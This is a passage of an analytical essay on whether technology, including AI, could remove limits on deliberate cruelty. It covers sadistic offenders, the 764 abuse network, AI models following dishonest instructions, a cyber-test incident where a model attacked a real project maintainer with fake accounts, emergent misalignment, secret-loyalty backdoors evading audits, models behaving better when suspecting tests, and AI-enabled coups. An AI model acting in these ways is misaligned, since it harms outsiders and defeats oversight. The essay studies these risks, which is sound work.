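Criminals who torture strangers risk life in prison, often without being paid or ordered to do it. Their crimes are therefore better evidence of a strong wish to make others suffer than survey answers about eternal pain, which people can give without risk. The more recent crimes also show what can happen when technology makes such crimes easier.

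### Thirty sadistic offenders

*The Sexually Sadistic Criminal and His Offenses* (Dietz, Hazelwood and Warren, 1990) describes 30 men who deliberately tortured their victims to arouse themselves sexually. The researchers' 1992 article for the FBI gives more detail. Most of the cases came to them through the FBI's centre for analysing violent crime. They used police files, trial transcripts, victims' statements, and diaries, letters and recordings that the men had made. They interviewed only five of the men, who revealed less about their desires in the interviews than in their private records.

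The paper counts a man as a sexual sadist only if the victim's suffering excites him, so extreme brutality isn't enough. It excludes two escaped prisoners who raped a woman, beat her and her partner, and left them to die, arguing that a sexual sadist would not have walked away while his victims were still begging for mercy.

One of the 30 wrote that his most important aim was "to make her suffer". One man revived an unconscious victim so that he could go on enjoying her suffering. He wasn't seeking information, unlike the CIA, whose medics kept detainees fit for questioning. His act is clearer evidence than anything in the records of Stalin, Mao or Hitler that someone wanted more suffering than his victim's body allowed.

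Even here, the man who wanted a woman to suffer also wanted power over her. He said that no power over another person is greater than the power to inflict pain, and he called the pleasure of complete domination the essence of sadism. He may have valued her pain largely as proof of his control. His motive made little difference to the victim, because she could not have ended the pain by confessing or paying a ransom.

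Eighteen of the men held victims captive for more than 24 hours. Twenty-two of them killed at least 187 people, and 17 killed three or more. The men usually planned their crimes carefully, and many hid the bodies. Killing may have been part of what excited some of them, but it also removed a witness. A man who killed mainly to avoid arrest might have kept his victim alive and suffering for longer if he had not feared detection.

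The men who killed repeatedly were evidently not satisfied for long, and in most cases only arrest could be expected to stop them. One man had raped more than 50 women, with increasing violence, and was considering murder when police caught him. Another had held two girls for more than two days when rescuers reached them.

Much longer captivity was possible without advanced technology. In Austria, Josef Fritzl imprisoned his daughter in a cellar for 24 years, until one of the children born there fell seriously ill in 2008 and needed hospital care. His aims seem to have been sex and control, so he did not clearly want suffering for its own sake. But his case shows that one person could secretly do in his own house what nearly all the regimes described earlier chose not to do.

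The 30 men are extreme even among sadistic offenders. *Offender and Offense Characteristics of Sexual Sadists* compares them with 29 less violent sadistic offenders and 28 non-sadistic sexual offenders from a hospital in Ottawa. Some characteristics were specific to the sadists, others were common among sexually aggressive men in general, and several appeared only in the original 30. Many sadists never commit a crime, apparently because an imagined victim, or a partner acting as one, is enough for them. Some only fantasise, according to the FBI article, and others find consenting partners.

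### Coercion at a distance

Members of the online network known as 764 can abuse victims without leaving home, whereas the 30 men had to get a victim to a secluded place and keep her there. Members befriend children on games and social media, blackmail them, and force them to hurt themselves or perform sexual acts on camera. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska, reports that a 15-year-old in Texas founded the network in January 2021. Most victims are between 11 and 17, and many perpetrators are also under 18.

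Distance hardly limits these offenders. In April 2025 the US authorities arrested two alleged leaders of 764, a 21-year-old living in Greece and a 20-year-old in North Carolina. In August 2026 a court sentenced another member, 27-year-old Kyle Spitze, to 77 years, a record according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *‘Definition of evil’* links him to 30 victims around the world. The 30 sadistic offenders also had many victims, but had to capture them one by one.

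The number of known cases has risen quickly. The FBI had more than 250 investigations into 764 in May 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). By December it had more than 350, although that figure includes similar groups. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that all 56 FBI field offices were involved. In March the FBI warned in an open letter of a sharp increase in the network's activity, as Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues note in *Prosecuting 764*.

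Far fewer people have faced charges. NCITE counted 33 in the United States by 20 December 2025, including members of two earlier groups whose tactics 764 copied. All 31 of those facing federal charges were male. More than half of the federal indictments of 764 members came in 2025. After the founder's arrest in 2021, which led to an 80-year sentence, the network split into subgroups that kept recruiting.

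Part of the rise reflects more attention from the authorities and technology companies. The Daily Wire reported that arrests resulting from FBI investigations of "nihilistic violent extremism", a category that includes 764, rose by 490% in the 2025 fiscal year. But the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in 'nihilistic violent extremism' arrests this year* reports that the bureau's director put the increase in arrests related to 764 itself at 20%. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received more than 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation in 2025, over 125% more than the year before. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes most of that increase to better reporting by companies.

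### Cruelty, status, ideology and money

Investigators disagree about what members of 764 want. Europol (2026), the European Union's police agency, says that violence is "often an end in itself" in The Com, the wider network to which 764 belongs. The US Department of Justice's *Member of ‘764’ Network Sentenced for Possession of Child Sexual Abuse Material* refers to political, social or religious goals. Elsewhere the department says that these goals come mainly from a hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse. NCITE finds that members are driven mainly by hostility towards society and a fascination with violence, and often act to gain status rather than advance a cause.

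The official label, "nihilistic violent extremism", is also disputed. Parents4Peace, an organisation concerned with extremism, reports that the terrorism analyst Bennett Clifford called it a contradiction in terms, because a nihilist rejects the idea that any goal has meaning. The group No Lives Matter has publicly broken with 764 over ideological purity, so at least some participants take their doctrines seriously. Others may use extremist symbols mostly to shock. Europol mentions both possibilities.

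Status is the motive best supported by individual cases. According to CyberScoop, Alexis Chavez, who led an offshoot of 764 and received a 40-year sentence, coerced girls "for notoriety". Europol explains that users rise in the network by producing or extorting more extreme material, often live while others cheer. Someone like Chavez may hurt people only to gain status, and might do something harmless instead if the same audience admired him for it.

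But a recording of a child in distress earns status only if other members enjoy it or take it as proof of ruthlessness. At least some viewers probably want to see the suffering, even if the person who causes it mainly wants their approval. Court records contain more information about the people who produce the material than about those who watch it. Jack Rocker, a 19-year-old from Florida, had sorted his collection into labelled folders, including one for self-harm. He denied having been involved in 764 as an adult. The collection alone doesn't show whether he enjoyed the pain, the sexual content or belonging to a secret group.

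Most sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images, is committed for money, but little of what 764 does is. NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, about 16 times as many as it received of sadistic exploitation (NCMEC, 2026). Financial sextortion has also led to suicides, including those of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States. The blackmailers presumably wanted the boys' money rather than their suffering. The internet has made both crimes easier, and the one committed for money is much more common, at least among reported cases.

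### What the internet changed

These networks are the closest thing to a real test of whether technology can remove the limits on cruelty. They support the third premise in one important respect. A teenager with no money, staff or physical power over anyone can now torment children in several countries, which was practically impossible before the internet. According to NCITE, members recruit on ordinary platforms such as Discord, Roblox and Instagram, so the technology didn't need to be designed for cruelty.

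These cases are a poorer test of the second premise, that people already wanted to do more harm than they could. Nobody knows what members of 764 would have done without the internet. Chavez was a child when another member introduced him to an offshoot of the network in 2022. He might otherwise have found another way to hurt people, or he might never have wanted to. Online groups offer approval and ready-made aims as well as victims, so they may create some of the desire they help to satisfy. If so, counting the people who now want others to suffer would underestimate how many might want it later.

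These crimes still have other limits. Victims can die, tell a parent or go to the police, and offenders can go to prison. The desire for status also makes exposure more likely. Most of the 30 sadistic offenders kept records of their crimes but usually hid them, while members of 764 need other people to see theirs. One of the first known prosecutions, in New York in 2021, began after several anonymous tips to the FBI. An offender who wanted only to make victims suffer would have no reason to publish anything.

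AI use is documented much more widely in child sexual exploitation generally than in these networks. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. More than 275 real victims have been identified in such material since 2023. Some offenders use AI to turn existing images of abused children into new ones, which harms those children again. But these figures are not broken down by motive, and most of the offenders may want sexual images rather than suffering. In the known cases from the 764 network, people rather than AI befriended and blackmailed the victims.

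An invented image would also be of limited use to a member of 764, because it wouldn't prove that he had power over anyone. Members often make victims display the offender's online name, which shows others that a real person obeyed. AI could help such people more by talking to many children at once than by making images.

### Tormenting chatbots and game characters

A simulated victim can't die for good or go to the police, and tormenting one requires no accomplices. Many people have already abused simulated characters. Players of The Sims have been killing their characters for amusement since 2000. In 2022 the journalist Ashley Bardhan reported in Futurism that some users of Replika, an app that provides an artificial companion, boasted online about insulting and threatening their chatbots. One described a routine of abusing the chatbot and apologising to it the next day. Other users enjoy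 putting AI characters through gory or frightening scenes.

Most of this is weak evidence of an intrinsic motive. People also kill characters out of curiosity, to test the software or to write a horror story, and most presumably believe they aren't hurting anything. Someone whose pleasure depends on believing the victim suffers, as in Chester's migraine experiment, should find a chatbot disappointing unless he thinks it can feel, or can forget for a while that it can't.

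People may easily forget that a virtual victim isn't real. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, which Mel Slater and his colleagues published in 2006, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. Many showed signs of stress, even though they knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. If unreal distress can upset ordinary people, it could probably also please a sadist. Researchers could test this by giving users good reasons to think that a character either could or could not feel, and then seeing who lost interest when they thought it could not. The most worrying users would be those who tormented the character more when they thought it could feel.

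In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its AI models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat app. It intended this for rare, extreme cases in which a user kept making harmful requests or being abusive. The models were supposed to end a conversation only after repeatedly trying to redirect it, or if the user asked them to. They were not supposed to end it if someone might be in immediate danger. The user could start a new conversation at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

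The decision shows that some users persist after repeated refusals, but not that they want to hurt the model. Anthropic's examples included requests for sexual content involving children and for information that could help someone commit mass violence. People who make such requests want the content, and would probably be equally satisfied to get it from a search engine. A user who insults a model for an hour is more likely to be acting out of cruelty, though he may be angry or bored.

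The decision also does not establish that Claude suffers. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had shown "apparent distress" in tests with people seeking harmful content, but a model trained on human writing could produce the same words without feeling anything. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and introduced the feature as an inexpensive precaution. Whether digital minds could be victims is a separate question from whether people would try to hurt them.

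### Cases without a population rate

All of the criminal cases are known because someone discovered the crime, which can bias the picture of sadistic offenders in both directions. The 30 men were unusually violent, which made them more likely to interest the FBI. But *Sadistic Sexual Crimes Against Children* reports that sadistic offenders tend to plan their crimes, choose isolated places and destroy evidence, so the most careful may never appear in any study. The children whom 764 targets may also be too ashamed or frightened to report what happened.

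Figures for how common sadism is among offenders don't solve this problem. *Sexual violence, deviance, and the paraphilias in American psychiatry, 1952–2013* cites the 1980 American psychiatric manual, according to which fewer than 10% of rapists are sexual sadists. That is a share of the rapists researchers had studied, and the share of the whole population must be far smaller.

The FBI's count can't provide a population rate either. About 350 people are under investigation in a country of roughly 340 million, or about one in a million. Some of them may be innocent, and others may want status more than suffering, so the true share of Americans who want to make strangers suffer could be lower. It could also be many times higher, because the count leaves out people the FBI has not found and people who have the wish but are still afraid to act on it.

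## Tests of whether AI models would take part in cruelty

Torturing regimes needed staff, and some of the staff refused or avoided the work. Using AI instead would remove this limit only if the AI refused less often than people do. Researchers have directly compared how often people and AI models refuse, but mostly with requests to be dishonest, which is far milder than cruelty and much easier to measure.

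### Following dishonest instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game in which players roll a die in private and earn one cent for each point they report. Players can lie and report a six every time. In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report for them. The researchers gave these instructions to four AI models and to 975 other people, whom they paid to comply.

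When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. The models' compliance fell to about 60% in a second experiment, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, although refusing cost them money. The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the gap, because in the die game models also obeyed instructions written for people, and many people refused instructions written for models.

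These people refused far more often than the men of Battalion 101, but they had no officer or comrades watching them and only a few cents to lose. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much resistance a ruler would avoid by replacing people with AI.

People were also less honest when they delegated. About 95% of players were honest when they reported their rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, and only about 15% were when they just had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues think that a vague goal spares people the discomfort of asking outright for a lie. Similarly, someone seeking retribution might hesitate to describe a punishment in detail but still tell an AI to give the guilty what they deserve. A sadist would have less use for this vagueness,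 since he may enjoy the details.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and misreporting a die roll hardly hurts anyone. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, comes closer to cruelty, with 110 malicious tasks in categories that include fraud and harassment. Leading models of the time attempted surprisingly many of them. Köbis and colleagues still describe the best commercial models' safeguards as strong, though imperfect, against familiar kinds of harm such as hate speech. Those models may have cheated at dice so readily because their developers had never trained them to refuse that request.

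### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including threats and cruel stories, and at that stage it has no settled tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency later by training the model on examples of refusals and rewarding it for declining harmful requests. Many also run separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. A developer who wants an obedient model can skip these steps, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can train it further for their own purposes.

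Köbis and colleagues also tested whether written warnings would stop the cheating. A general reminder about fairness and harm helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting, which worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. A company can use such warnings to guard against misuse by its customers, but they offer no protection if the person who wants the harm also decides which warnings the model receives.

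*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) is an early paper on who might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven candidates, including armies, corporations, doomsday cults and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. None of the eleven wants suffering for its own sake, although the paper also cites a catalogue of possible AI failures that includes systems with the goal of causing suffering. Pistono and Yampolskiy worried that openly published code would let people with little technical skill turn a safe system into a malevolent one, but they expected openness to attract more people who would find and fix faults.

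### An attack on a stranger

Models can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

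Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary of its own earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking was out of scope and would do harm.

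Anthropic had already examined similar incidents from its own tests and described the problem as recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. AISI's replay supports this reading. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other edits, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An agent that wanted to hurt the maintainer would have had no reason to stop because of a rule about the exercise. The attack was a means of completing the task, and the model seems to have given almost no weight to the maintainer's interests.

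The unchanged attack rate is, by itself, weaker evidence against malice. Chester's migraine experiment suggests that a sadist who learns that the victim is real should become keener to attack. But Mythos 5 was already attacking so consistently that an increase would have been hard to detect.

The model often justified the attack by arguing that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is completing the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

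They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
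| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models that never attempted delivery, Opus 5.5 mostly treated the attack as forbidden or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

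An AI that completes its task regardless of who gets hurt would serve a cruel ruler just as well as one that shares his wishes. But nobody asked these models to hurt a person, and all the tests involved hacking. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence that the results extend to other kinds of work.

### Models that turn hostile after narrow training

Training might also make a model hostile by accident. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) credits Jan Betley and colleagues with discovering this effect. In 2025 they trained models on examples containing insecure code that the users had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and expressed harmful preferences on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

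The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the original models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The models seem to have picked up something about the intention behind the examples.

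One explanation is that the training brings out a character the model had already learned from human writing. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal pattern of activity, which its researchers called a "toxic persona" feature, that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature made a model more or less misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran similar experiments on four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening a single feature in a previously well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

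*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a stronger test on one model. Blocking a small group of persona-related patterns throughout the harmful training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same patterns to a model that had received no harmful training produced rates of up to 45.4%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. They found that a model gives more evil answers to questions that are closer to its training examples, with distance measured in the model's representations from before the harmful training. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one misaligned model to another.

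Two other studies suggest that any such persona is unstable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful training, their answers moved towards the extremes and became less consistent for the same character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting versions described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful answers but still identified as aligned AI systems.

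The persona account is more worrying, because a hostile character could surface in situations unrelated to the training, including ones where the model has real power. If Li and colleagues are right, the hostility should fade as situations become less like the training examples, and developers could better predict where it would appear. The blocking experiment is good evidence that persona patterns matter in the model it used. But a correlation of −0.73 is also strong, and each explanation may account for part of the effect.

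Neither of them implies that the models want anyone to suffer. These studies mostly measure what models write in reply to questions, and a model that writes something vicious may only be continuing a villain's lines. A test like the noise experiment in which students had to work for each blast would give a model the chance to hurt someone even though doing so would set back its own task. None of the research on emergent misalignment described here includes a test like that.

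### The reward with the wrong sign

An older accident at OpenAI shows how a programming mistake can make a system pursue what its designers least want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters liked. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what the raters would like least.

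Such a mistake would usually produce gibberish. But the same bug also reversed a penalty that kept the text close to normal language, and the two reversals together kept the text fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

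Some writers on s-risks worry about a much larger version of this mistake. A system that has learned in detail what people value has also learned what they most want to avoid, and one wrong sign could make it pursue what they want to avoid. The accident makes this conceivable, but the researchers noticed the problem as soon as they looked at the output. A catastrophe would require the error to go unnoticed until the system was too powerful to correct. The model also produced explicit text because raters had been told to mark it down, so the bug had nothing to do with suffering as such.

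### When training could favour spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk ask what could make an AI spiteful. Evolutionary game theory suggests two situations in which competition can favour spite.

In the first, agents succeed by scoring higher than their rivals rather than by scoring well, so spite can help an agent that has few rivals and can hurt them while giving up few points. If one of *N* agents gives up *c* points to make a rival lose *h* points, the average score of the others falls by *h*/(*N* − 1). The spiteful agent gains relative to that average only if *h*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*. With two agents tied at 10, giving up one point to destroy three turns the tie into a 9–7 win. With 1,000 agents, the same act lowers the others' average by only 0.003 points and leaves the attacker behind.

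In the second situation, rivals can tell whether an agent is spiteful. They may give way to an agent that they know will retaliate even at a loss to itself, so a spiteful agent can do better than a reasonable one. If they can't tell which agents are spiteful, an agent that retaliates loses points without deterring anyone. Being able to tell could matter more with AIs than with people, because developers or other AIs might be able to inspect a system's code or test it many times.

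Much of today's training lacks the first condition. Developers often score a model's answer against its other answers to the same question, but the attempts run separately and cannot interfere with one another. The risk would be higher if developers trained small groups of agents to compete for reward in a shared environment where they could sabotage each other. Even then, the agents might learn to do harm only as a means of winning, as a chess program takes its opponent's pieces. One sign of real spite would be an agent that kept harming a rival when it no longer gained anything by it.

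Spite towards other AIs would not in itself amount to mass torture either. It could endanger people if it extended to them, because severe pain frustrates a person's preferences more thoroughly than almost anything else.

### From present models to later ones

AISI's results show no steady trend that could be projected forward. The more capable Mythos 5 attempted attacks more often than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's later models attempted very few. Better training may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced the biased reasoning seen in these incidents.

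The later models may also have been better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models had become safer or behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

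Asking the models what they would do is not a reliable alternative. Mythos 5 carried on with attacks that, when questioned, it described as harmful. In Anthropic's investigation, it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Most of these tests use models that companies have tried to make safe. When such a model takes part in something harmful, it shows that AI can already do that kind of work, but a refusal mainly reflects the company's training choices. A government that trained its own model could choose differently, so good behaviour in public models is more reassuring about ordinary users, including offenders like the members of 764, than about a ruler with his own developers.

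## The argument that AI would remove the limits, step by step

An obedient AI could replace a torturer's staff, but his victims could still die, news of his crimes could still get out, and rivals or foreign armies could still remove him. The argument's third premise is that advanced AI could remove these limits too. The technologies this would require are at very different stages. Anyone with the right files can already copy an AI system exactly, but researchers don't know whether copying a human mind will ever be possible.

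### Death and the speed of a mind

The most direct way to keep a victim alive for longer would be to stop ageing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that AI could speed up research so much that the biological limits on lifespan effectively disappear. As of December 2026, no treatment comes close to this, and the longest verified human lifespan is 122 years.

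Life extension would also help a torturer less than one might expect. It would not prevent death from injury or despair. The regimes described earlier killed prisoners they could have held for decades, so old age rarely ended their prisoners' suffering. If a regime took about 12,000 prisoners, as S-21 did, and held each for 1,000 years, the total would be 12 million years of imprisonment, which is appalling but far below the scale of an s-risk.

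Digital minds would increase the possible number of victims much more. A whole-brain emulation is a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain at some level of detail. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that developing such a system would take vastly more computing than running it, so whoever had one could make many more with comparatively little computing. The owner could also save a mind, restart it after any damage, and run it faster than a brain.

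One million minds running at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar year would live through 1,000,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1 billion subjective years. This is more than 80 times the total for the 12,000 prisoners, and it takes one year instead of a thousand. But the world's eight billion people together live through eight billion years every calendar year, so this would still not meet Baumann's requirement that an s-risk exceed all past suffering by several orders of magnitude. To meet it, the torture would have to last a very long time or involve far more minds. Because the factors multiply, ten times as many minds at ten times the speed would live through 100 billion years in one calendar year.

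The sum is correct only if a mind running 1,000 times as fast has 1,000 times as much experience in an hour, which nobody has been able to check. It must also be right to count every copy separately. If all the copies went through exactly the same thing, some philosophers would say that there was only one experience, however many computers produced it.

Emulation is still far from making any of this possible. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Bradley and Saad describe a map of the central part of a fruit fly's brain, with about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections. They also report that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. The simulation is imperfect and covers only some of the worm's behaviour.

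Researchers have run much larger simulations, but these are cruder and slow. One supercomputer simulation reproduced the resting activity of a model cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, but ran 600 times slower than real time. Running it 1,000 times faster than real time would require a 600,000-fold speedup. Simulating a million minds at that speed with the same method would take about 600 billion times as much computing, and the model covered only one part of the brain. Bradley and Saad think detailed emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive, but add that AI could automate some of the research and bring them sooner.

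They also imagine how the first human emulation might come about. Their fictional company builds "Emma" from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error. She runs for the computational equivalent of several million years before she reaches even a state like dreaming or psychosis. The story illustrates how emulations might suffer incidentally, and on a huge scale, before any malevolent actor gained access to one, though it is not a forecast.

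### A thousand-year sentence

The philosopher Rebecca Roache has already considered using such technologies for punishment. In August 2013, a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years. They had starved, abused and murdered him. On the same day, in *Enhanced punishment*, Roache called the sentences "almost laughably inadequate" and asked how technology might make such sentences more severe.

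She discussed robot prison officers, prisons designed to make time seem to pass slowly, and life extension, which could make a life sentence last several hundred years. Another idea was to upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than normal, so that the criminal would serve 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. That would cost taxpayers much less than a thousand years of prison. After a few more hours of treatment, the criminal might return to the world, fully rehabilitated, on the same day.

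After newspapers reported these ideas as proposals, Roache said in *The future of punishment* (2014) that she endorsed none of them and had meant them as a philosophical exercise. The New Atlantis was not convinced, and complained that she had given detailed reasons for the punishments and only cursory ones against them. Roache admitted that her first post was more emotional than her usual writing, and that she should have explained the difference between raising an idea and endorsing it.

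Roache still saw a problem for people who believe in retribution. They hold that a punishment should be proportional to the crime, but rules against inhumane treatment make this very hard when the crime is torturing a child. Technology might let a state make a sentence more severe without breaking those rules. She had no wish to see this happen, but suspected that "somebody might make a case for it". It would take only a retributive motive and an ordinary criminal court, not a sadist or a dictator.

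One of several readers who objected pointed out that extreme punishment requires no new technology, because the old instruments of torture still work. Britain doesn't use them because it considers them wrong, and would presumably reject a thousand-year sentence for the same reason. This is a good answer for a country that keeps its scruples, but not for a regime without any, whose only limit is that victims die.

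Another reader doubted that a longer life in prison was a harsher punishment, since most people on death row fight to have their sentences changed to life imprisonment. Roache agrees that the severity is unclear. A third reader pointed out that the change could happen without anyone deciding on it. Courts already pass finite sentences much longer than a human life, and if life extension became a right, prisoners might have to serve them in full.

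Roache's own doubts were about uploading, because she thought philosophers might never settle whether it would move a person into a computer, kill him, or merely copy him. The question matters more to a retributivist than to a sadist, who only needs a victim who can feel. If the upload is only a copy, it is arguably a new person who has committed no crime, so someone who wants the guilty to suffer has no reason to hurt it. But a fanatic who already holds whole peoples guilty might not care whether it is a copy.

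### Guards, soldiers and coups

Roache suggested that prisons cannot be too unpleasant because human officers have to manage the prisoners safely, and that robots would remove this constraint. One of her readers replied that many prisons, past and present, have been very cruel. The record of S-21 supports him, and regimes have generally been able to find guards for cruel prisons.

People matter more as a limit on who holds power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which examines how civilians could lose control of a state's AI systems, draws on earlier research showing that rulers need and fear their armed forces. Soldiers can refuse an order or turn on the person who gave it. A unit is also more likely to join a coup if it expects others to join, so a plot can collapse because people doubt it will succeed.

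*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him and would carry out illegal orders. Someone with access to the training process could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

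Someone outside politics could also take power this way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how AI companies use their systems internally, imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without oversight, some of them begin to use it to consolidate power and pursue personal aims. This matters for the fourth premise because voters and rival politicians never get to judge such people.

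Parts of these scenarios are already feasible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained test models of three sizes to secretly favour a particular person or group. Auditors without access to the models' inner workings seldom detected the loyalty, though they did better once they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples. This is more reassuring about an outsider who tampers with the data than about a company head who can decide whether anyone checks it.

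As of December 2026, AI can do much of the office work of a police state, and the models described earlier followed dishonest instructions far more often than people did. But no state can yet guard its prisons, supply its army or repair its power stations without human workers. Anyone who wanted sole use of the best AI would also need a large lead over everyone else, but several companies in the United States and China are working on comparable systems.

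An AI army would also create new dependencies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI increases a state's power to coerce but makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Even if a dictator no longer had to fear his generals, his software engineers might be a threat to him.

Dividing control between several groups is an old protection against coups, and the same work considers a digital version. It helps only if no single coalition can block every route by which the lawful government could recover control. For example, buying AI for the police from one company and AI for the army from another gives a country no protection if both systems run in the same data centres, because whoever controls the data centres can shut down both.

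The most serious objection to the coup scenario, raised in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, is that a person attempting such a coup has to trust the AI systems to seize power for him. He cannot easily use people to keep the systems in check, because most people oppose what he is doing. If the systems have aims of their own, they could take power for themselves. That risk is enormous, and it might deter a cautious would-be tyrant.

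AI systems that seized power might kill everyone, but unless they had somehow acquired a wish to hurt people, most of the suffering they caused would be incidental. The objection is also weaker against a ruler who already controls a state, because he has loyal officials who can supervise the AI while it gradually replaces them.

### Secrecy, revolt and succession

Once in power, a ruler could use AI to detect opposition early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. A regime could also save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so loyalty would not fade as it can in human staff.

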